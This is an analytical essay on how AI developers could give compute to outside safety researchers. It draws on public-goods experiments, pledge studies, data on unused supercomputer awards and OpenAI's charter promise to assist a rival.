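A developer could also offer to match what other funders give. This differs from a lead gift, which a donor makes outright at the start of a campaign in the hope that others will follow. Economic theory gives some reason to prefer a match. Suppose a foundation has 120 units of resources and, as in the neutrality example, its payoff is private use multiplied by total research. With no other funder, it spends 60 units on research. If a developer gives 60 units outright, the foundation cuts its own spending to 30, and total research is 90. If the developer instead matches each unit up to 60, the foundation keeps spending 60, and total research is 120. The developer pays 60 units either way, but with the match the foundation loses a unit of the developer's money for every unit it cuts.

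A match with a low cap works like an outright gift. If the developer matches only the first 30 units, the foundation spends 45 and the total is 75, the same as after an outright gift of 30. The foundation already planned to give more than the cap, so the match doesn't affect its decision about the last unit. Similarly, a company that offers to match "up to $5 million" to a foundation that always gives $10 million is in effect making a lead gift.

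The matching groups in the 2016 experiment show that even an active match can fail to make contributing worthwhile. The producers usually contributed less than the donors had offered to match, so another token would have been matched. But four people shared each matching token, so the producer who contributed gained only 0.25 from it. With the 0.4 from the account, the total return was 0.65, less than the one token the producer gave up. If the whole matching token had gone to the producer who contributed, the return would have been 1.4, and even a selfish player would have contributed. Donors got back 31% of the money they offered.

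A similar problem could arise if a developer matched the total contributions of several universities and the universities divided the extra compute equally. Each university would pay for its whole contribution but receive only a fraction of the match on it. Matching each university's contribution separately would avoid this.

Evidence on charitable donors is more encouraging but inconsistent. Struwe and colleagues, citing a review by Epperson and Reif, write that people in laboratory experiments donate more when the matching rate is higher, while field experiments with real charities have mixed results. Readers of such results need to separate the donors' own money from the match. If a donor gives $100 without a match and $80 with a one-for-one match, the charity's income rises to $160 even though the match has crowded out $20 of the donor's own money.

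A lead gift may work better when other funders are unsure whether a project is any good, because they can treat a knowledgeable donor's gift as a recommendation. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project after its launch, which fits this pattern, but they may have had other reasons, such as the quality of the applications. To learn more, a developer could take a large group of small funders, offer a match to a randomly chosen half, and give outright to the projects that the other half support. It would learn little from the same test with only a few large funders.

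### Unequal resources

Transfers move resources from a richer party to a poorer one, so it also matters how much each contributes. In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) found that poorer players gave the same absolute amount as richer ones, and therefore a larger share of what they had. Models based on altruism or a dislike of inequality had predicted otherwise.

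If a transfer left this pattern unchanged, it would not raise total contributions, because both players would give the same amount before and after it. The neutrality result also predicts no increase, though in that case the giver cuts its research and the recipient does more. But an experiment that compares rich and poor players doesn't show what happens when one gives money to the other. A gift may create a sense of obligation that starting with more money does not.

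How much people contribute can also depend on how much others in their group have. Sreedhar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players had $20, $50 or $80. Those with $80 contributed much less in mixed groups than in groups where everyone had $80, while the other players contributed about the same in mixed and equal groups. The largest companies may therefore not give in proportion to their wealth, even if they can afford to.

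Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied players who differed in both productivity and resources. Overall welfare was highest when the more productive players also had more resources. When the less productive players had more, cooperation quickly broke down. This somewhat supports giving compute to the teams that would use it best, even if other teams have less.

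Hauser and colleagues also found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation. They study direct reciprocity, in which people cooperate now because others will stop cooperating later if they don't. An example with invented numbers shows why direct reciprocity needs some equality. Suppose a developer has 140 units and a university group has 20, and every contributed unit returns 0.75 to each of them. If both contribute everything, the developer loses 35 units on its own contribution (140 × 0.25) and gains 15 from the group's (20 × 0.75). The developer would be better off if neither contributed, so the group's threat to stop contributing gives it no reason to contribute. With 80 units each, the developer would lose 20 and gain 60, so the same threat would give it a reason to contribute.

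In this example, the developer gains from cooperating only if it has less than three times the group's computing power. A transfer of more than 20 units would bring the two within that limit, so it could make lasting cooperation possible even if it did nothing for research in the first year. The gap between a real developer and a university is far larger, and no plausible grant would close it. Outside researchers are more likely to have leverage over developers through something other than computing power, such as skills or a reputation for independence.

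### Whether pledges predict contributions

Most experiments on pledges are about climate agreements, where countries set their own targets and nobody can force them to comply. Nobody can enforce voluntary pledges of compute either. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put 195 students in Germany into groups of five. Each student had 20 chips, five worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100.

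The students set a group target, announced non-binding individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Everyone could see what the others had pledged and given. In most groups, students also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

On average, pledges fell short of targets and contributions fell short of pledges. After accounting for other factors, such as what students expected the others to give, each extra chip a student pledged was associated with about 0.3 more chips contributed. Small pledges predicted contributions much more reliably than large ones, because students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

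Successful groups tended to contribute more early on. Members of the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips gave an average of 12.6 chips each in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer. Those six groups had pledged an average of 74.5 chips, which would have given them about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe had they kept their pledges. One or two members giving little at the start was usually enough to make a group fail, partly because others then gave less.

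Grading had less effect on contributions than on promises. Students who knew that the others would grade them at the end contributed 19% more than those in groups without grades, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). The average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. Grades at the earlier points had no clear effect on contributions. When students graded one another between the stages, they based the grades on what each person had given so far, not on pledges.

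These results suggest that other developers and funders should look most closely at how much of a multi-year pledge is delivered in the first quarter. A company that promised 100,000 chip-hours and provided 25,000 in the first three months would give rivals a better reason to join in than one that promised a million starting next year. A public report on deliveries might help too, but the experiment gives only weak support for relying on criticism alone.

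A second experiment had almost the opposite result on compliance, but its results are just as discouraging for pledges. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) recruited 371 people from the National University of Singapore's subject pool to play in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for that round. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, but selfish players would produce 25.8.

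After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. Members proposed their own limits, voted on them and then decided individually whether to join. In groups with pledges alone, members joined 85% of the time and kept their promises 90% of the time. But they produced an average of 23.6 units, against 23.5 in groups that made no pledges. Only a third of the pledges were below what the same player had produced in the opening rounds, so most players could keep their promises without producing less.

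Fines for breaking a pledge raised compliance to 98% but didn't reduce production, which was still 24.0 units. Players could avoid the fines by staying out of the agreement or promising little, and the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33% to 19%. Del Ponte and colleagues also let some players award reputation points, with a tree planted in the winner's name, but this didn't reduce production either.

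A company can therefore keep a pledge in full without contributing more than it would have anyway. If it already uses 6% of its research compute for safety and pledges 5%, an auditor will find that it kept its promise even if it changes nothing. A useful pledge has to state what the company was doing beforehand. Legal penalties for missing a target could backfire if companies set their own targets, because the safest response would be to promise less.

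Most of the earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review also found that non-binding pledges failed to improve cooperation. They mention one promising alternative, which Schmidt and Ockenfels tested by having players propose a single commitment that would apply to everyone. Players contributed more this way than when each chose a separate commitment, although the study had no comparison groups without commitments. The equivalent for developers would be a share of compute that every company had to give outside researchers. Companies would no longer be tempted to promise less than their rivals, but they would first have to agree on the share.

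### From students to rival companies

Blanco and colleagues warn against applying laboratory results directly to policy. Their players were strangers in random groups who could not talk and had no dealings with one another outside the game. Developers, by contrast, know one another, hire one another's staff and can negotiate for months. Del Ponte and colleagues cite evidence that free conversation improves cooperation in games like these, so the results may understate how much companies that can meet and bargain would cooperate.

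These experiments may also overstate how much AI developers would contribute. In a public goods game, no player is worse off because another player has more tokens, but a developer that lends out its chips while a rival trains a new model may lose customers to that rival. A prize for the player who kept the most tokens would have made the games more like the AI industry, and none of the experiments offered one.

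The stakes and the decision-makers also differ. Players in the 2016 experiment earned about €12 on average for an hour, and each decided alone and on the spot. A company's grant goes through managers, lawyers and perhaps a board, who may be less swayed by gratitude or annoyance. A grant agreement can also prevent some of the failures in these games by tying the chips to a specific project.

Many outside researchers also lack capacity, unlike the producers in the 2016 experiment. Those producers contributed less than a quarter of their tokens even without gifts, so they could have given much more. A team with four GPUs may already use all of them for safety research and still lack the compute for an experiment it wants to run. The poor results for equally shared gifts are therefore a weak argument against giving such a team more chips. They are more relevant to a large company or institute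 that could already do more shared research but chooses not to.

An average over many groups is a poor guide to what a single group will do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups playing under identical rules, with students grading one another at the end, contributed anywhere from 25 to 95 of their 100 chips. There is only one group of frontier developers, and whether it contributes a little or a lot could depend on whether one or two members hold back at the start.

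## What happens when offered resources go unused

Developers that watch one another for signs of holding back will sometimes see an offer of compute that leads to no research. This can have four causes:

- The giver withholds the resources, as OpenAI's leaders did when they refused their own safety team's requests for chips.
- The researchers refuse the offer, for instance to stay independent.
- The researchers want the resources but can't use them. They may have no engineer, the credits may expire too soon, the hardware may not suit the work, or the paperwork may take too long.
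- The giver attached a condition that nobody has met.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on public machines and resources donated by companies. In 2024 Nvidia offered it about $30 million worth of resources, according to FedTech (2024). The offer began with 1,000 node-months on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented computing service. A node is a single server, so this was enough to run about 83 servers for a year. By September 2025, slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed DGX Cloud as "On Pause", along with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), which explained the program to applicants, gave the same list in January 2026.

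Neither set of slides gives a reason for the pause. Researchers may have used every hour, in which case the donation was a success. Nvidia may have stopped giving, or too few researchers may have wanted the service. The pilot's website lists who won awards, but not how much of each award they used.

Even when the parties explain why a pledge went unfulfilled, the cause can be debatable. In a 2025 court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI said that Musk had pledged $1 billion when it was a nonprofit and that the commitment "was never satisfied—not even close." But OpenAI also said that Musk left because the other founders would neither give him control nor let his car company, Tesla, absorb the organization. A donor in that position could argue that the pledge depended on how the organization was run. OpenAI is a party to the dispute, so its account warrants some caution.

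The reason offered resources went unused should affect how much others trust the giver and the researchers. The entries in this table are judgments, not findings.

| Cause | Trust in the giver | Trust in the researchers | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver withholds | Should fall | Should not change | Requests for chips and the replies |
| Researchers refuse | Should fall only if the terms were bad | Should not fall if they explain why | The terms and a dated refusal |
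| Researchers can't use the offer | Should fall if the giver knew and did nothing | Should fall if they overstated their readiness | Job logs, staff lists, expiry dates |
| Condition never met | Depends on how likely the condition was and who judges it | Depends on whether they could have met it | The wording of the condition |

### How an observer's belief should change

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the cause can matter. Suppose a rival company thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's offer of compute is sincere. It expects a sincere offer to go unused 30% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time. It then learns that nobody used the offer. The chance that the offer was sincere is now

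(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.50 = 36%

Next, an audit finds that the researchers lacked the staff to use the compute. Say that a sincere offer has a 25% chance of going unused for this reason, and an insincere one a 20% chance. The calculation becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) ÷ (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.15 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 65%

After the audit finds a staff shortage, the rival trusts the developer slightly more than it did at the start, because staff shortages explain most cases in which a sincere offer goes unused but only a quarter of those in which an insincere offer does. If the audit had ruled out a shortage, the chance of sincerity would have fallen to about 11%. A rival that donates only if it thinks the developer is probably sincere would therefore donate if the audit found a shortage, but not if it ruled one out.

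The audit helps the developer less if it could have predicted the problem. A company that wants credit for a donation without spending much could choose recipients who have no engineers to use it. If the rival thinks an insincere offer has a 50% chance of going unused for lack of staff, then after the same audit it would put the chance that the offer was sincere at only 43%.

If a second offer also goes unused and nobody investigates why either did, belief falls further, from 36% to about 17%. This estimate assumes the two failures are independent. If both offers went to universities with the same shortage of engineers, the second failure adds little evidence about the developer.

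### How much compute researchers leave unused

No developer appears to have published the share of its safety credits that researchers used. The most detailed figures on take-up come from American public supercomputers, which serve all the sciences. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) covers 13,226 awards of computing time from July 2011 to December 2016.

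| Awards by size | Number of awards | Awards never used | Share of awarded units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,226 | 35% | 89% |
| Largest 1% | 133 | 0% | 97% |
| Largest 5% | 662 | 0.5% | 96% |
| Largest quarter | 3,525 | 17% | 91% |
| Smallest quarter | 3,512 | 55% | 39% |

A third of the awards went completely unused, but researchers still used 89% of the computing time because the unused awards were mostly small. The share of unused awards also overstates the problem, since Simakov and colleagues count each machine separately. A project that received time on three machines and needed only one would count as having two unused awards.

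Small awards went unused most often but accounted for little of the unspent compute time. Of roughly 900 million unspent units, about 660 million belonged to the largest quarter of awards and only 30 million to the smallest quarter. A funder that wants to save compute should therefore check on its largest recipients, even though they have the best record. It should also find out why so many small awards go unused if it wants to reach more researchers.

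Unspent time on a shared supercomputer doesn't necessarily leave a machine idle, because an award is permission to join the queue and other people's jobs can run instead. The system that Simakov and colleagues studied had a backlog, and they estimate that it would have needed 10% to 20% more machines for 95% of the waiting jobs to start immediately.

*Evaluating virtual hosted desktops for graphics-intensive astronomy* (2018) describes how researchers on free research clouds often claim a machine and then leave it idle. On many of these clouds, actual use can be as low as 10% even when researchers have claimed nearly all the capacity. They never see a bill, so nothing reminds them to give a machine back.

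A developer loses nothing when the usage credits it promised expire, but it pays for a reserved part of a cluster whether or not anyone runs a job. An unused reservation is therefore better evidence than expired credits that the developer meant the offer. It is also more wasteful, though the developer could reduce the waste by lending machines that it can take back after a week without activity.

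These figures are old and cover every field from physics to biology, so they can't show how many AI safety grants go unused. They do suggest that large and small recipients can have very different results, which a total doesn't show.

### Why researchers can't use what they are given

*Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) gives several reasons why AI researchers leave shared machines unused. It records the views of AI and computing experts who met for two days in May 2024, so it does not measure how common each reason is.

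Many researchers don't know that the national machines exist, and most have been unwilling to spend time learning to use them. Groups often run their own small clusters, and graduate students repair the machines and update the software. Once their experiments work there, moving to a national system means learning a new setup. A group's own machine is also available before a conference deadline, when a shared one may have a long queue. Applications for computing time usually require a detailed plan, but exploratory research changes as results come in.

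Much of this effort is the same for a large award as for a small one, which may explain the supercomputer figures. If a researcher spends 40 hours applying, moving the software and learning the system, and values each hour at $30, the effort costs $1,200, so a $1,000 award isn't worth using but a $50,000 award is. Credits for sending questions to a finished model need much less preparation, so small grants of that kind may be more likely to be used.

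Deadlines add to the problem. The NAIRR pilot asks for a proposal of less than three pages, but Dahan says a decision can take up to three months and gaining access another one to three weeks. Researchers must use the award within 12 months. Suppose a team wins 12,000 GPU-hours and plans to use 1,000 a month, and the 12 months begin on the day of the award. If the team needs three months to hire an engineer and then three weeks to gain access, it will have used only about 8,300 hours when the award expires.

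The pilot has tried to make its awards easier to use. It offers start-up awards of up to three months on one machine, with a decision within two weeks, so a team can test its software before asking for more. The National Science Foundation also paid for people to help researchers use the machines Nvidia donated. According to AIwire's *NSF Awards SDSC a Grant for NAIRR Pilot Research* (2024), it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to set up systems for research groups on Nvidia's DGX Cloud and monitor how well they ran.

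A developer could also pay for this help itself. In the earlier example, a $100,000 credit grant costs the developer 30 cents per dollar of list price to serve. If $60,000 of the credits are about to expire because the team has no engineer, the developer could replace them with $18,000 in cash for part-time technical help. That costs no more than serving the expiring credits would have, and it lets the team use the remaining $40,000 in credits.

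A program can get more of its resources used without helping the people who had trouble using them. The NAIRR pilot tells researchers to apply when they are ready to use the resources immediately, and its reviewers consider how prepared each team is. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it favors teams that already have engineers. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023. They ask whether researchers at institutions with fewer resources know how to use such machines. If those researchers never apply, their difficulties won't appear in figures for unused awards.

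### Refusing a gift before a negotiation

A party that could use a gift may still do better by refusing it. In *Stackelberg leadership and transfers in private provision of public goods*, Konrad, Buchholz and Lommerud (1997) study two parties who contribute to a public good one after the other. The first (the Stackelberg leader) can contribute little and leave the second to make up part of the shortfall. The second may then want to give the leader resources. The leader accepts if the two will never negotiate, because both gain, but refuses if they might later bargain over a joint plan and would go back to contributing separately if the talks failed.

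An example with invented numbers shows why. A public institute and a developer each have 80 units of resources. As in the earlier examples, each party's payoff is its private use multiplied by total research. The institute's private use is its other work. The institute sets its research budget first, and its best choice is to do no research, because the developer would cut half a unit of its own research for every unit the institute did. The developer then does 40 units, so the institute's payoff is 80 × 40 = 3,200 and the developer's is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

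Now the developer offers the institute 35 units. With 115 units, the institute would do best to carry out 57.5 units of research, and the developer would do none. The institute's payoff would rise to about 3,306 and the developer's to about 2,588. If these were the only effects, the institute should accept.

But suppose the two are about to negotiate a joint program. The best joint plan has 80 units of research and gives them a combined payoff of 6,400. Each insists on at least what it would get if the talks failed, and they split the rest of the payoff equally, as the standard Nash bargaining solution predicts here.

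| Institute's decision | Institute's payoff if talks fail | Developer's payoff if talks fail | Gain to split | Institute's payoff after a deal | Developer's payoff after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the gift | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Accepts the gift | 3,306 | 2,588 | 506 | 3,559 | 2,841 |

With the gift, the developer loses much less if talks fail, so the institute has less bargaining power and ends up about 440 points worse off than if it had refused. An observer who saw only the refusal might think the institute didn't want to cooperate, when it refused because it expected a better agreement.

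If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating how much compute each should contribute to a shared testing body, one of them might turn down another's chips to keep its bargaining position. There is no sign that any of them has done so. A small university group would have little reason to turn down compute for this purpose, because a developer wouldn't do more safety research just because the group did less.

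### Refusing a gift to stay independent

METR has a documented policy of refusing funding from all AI companies, so when it turns down money from one developer, rivals learn nothing about that company's sincerity. They would learn much more about a developer's terms if a researcher refused its grant but accepted grants from two others.

The NAIRR pilot lets researchers avoid company involvement without publicly turning a company down. The committee that matches proposals with machines includes a representative of every provider, including companies. Dahan explains that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from other partners. A team planning to look for flaws in a company's model might not want the company to read its plan. If many teams chose this option, a company might see few requests for its credits and wrongly conclude that researchers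 had no use for them.

Gil and Jha write that most academics can work on AI at large scale only by collaborating with companies, typically on problems that interest those companies. A group that turns down such a collaboration keeps control of its topic but may have to give up the experiment.

### How givers and rivals might react

No experiment seems to have tested whether an AI developer or its rivals give less after researchers leave the developer's offer unused. The nearest evidence comes from the laboratory games in the previous section, but producers in those games couldn't refuse a gift, so any conclusion about developers is an inference from a very different setting.

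Donors in Blanco and colleagues' matching game gradually stopped offering money after producers left some of it unclaimed. But donors also lost interest in the groups where every gift reached the producers, so unclaimed money can't be the whole explanation. Low contributions may have discouraged donors in both kinds of group.

An unmet condition may discourage the recipients as well, as it seems to have done in some groups in the 2020 experiment.

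Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge experiment bears more directly on what observers do. Players often gave less after seeing one or two members hold back, but they had no verified information about why. No one has tested whether an audit would have protected cooperation in those groups, as it does in the belief calculation.

A developer whose credits expire unused might also wrongly conclude that researchers already have enough compute. The Georgetown survey gives this view some support, but its respondents' preference for hiring people is also a reason to replace unused credits with cash.

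### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a much larger offer, which no rival has taken up. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggests a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

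OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether the assistance would include chips, staff or money, or who would decide whether a rival has met the condition. OpenAI would probably have to conclude that a competitor was ahead of it, shared its values and took safety seriously enough, and then give up its own attempt.

Trust need not fall because nobody has triggered a promise like this. If sincere and insincere companies were equally likely to see the condition go unmet, an observer who put the chance of sincerity at 60% should keep it there. Trust can fall if the company itself decides when the condition applies. Suppose the condition has a 20% chance of being met, and that a sincere company would announce it while an insincere one never would. If no announcement follows, the chance of sincerity falls to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.40), or about 55%.

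A pledge can earn trust even if nobody ever claims it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the charter clause as part of an attempt to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker account of negotiations over a deal with Microsoft. According to that account, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." The account says Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and that he now says he doesn't remember the exchange.

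Microsoft's veto would have made it harder for OpenAI to keep its charter's promise to assist a rival, even if the rival had met the condition. But assistance doesn't require a merger, so OpenAI could still have lent the rival chips or researchers unless another part of the deal prevented it.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Ilya Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement." According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles." Helen Toner, another board member at the time, disputed his claim that she had suggested the merger. Neither report describes the talks as a use of the charter's promise.

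The promise's current status is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of OpenAI's principles published on April 26, doesn't include it. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't commit to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the new statement doesn't explain what happened to the earlier promise.

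On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a reasonable objection to the charter's old promise, since two leading developers working as one would leave fewer independent companies to check their work. The argument also serves OpenAI's interest in continuing to compete. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models, which is close to what the promise was meant to prevent.

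The two companies have also discussed a much smaller form of help, which is testing each other's commercial models. In September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each would access the other's models through the service that customers use and would agree not to keep data from the tests. The reported terms involve no transfer of chips, but testing could begin without either company having to admit that the other was ahead.
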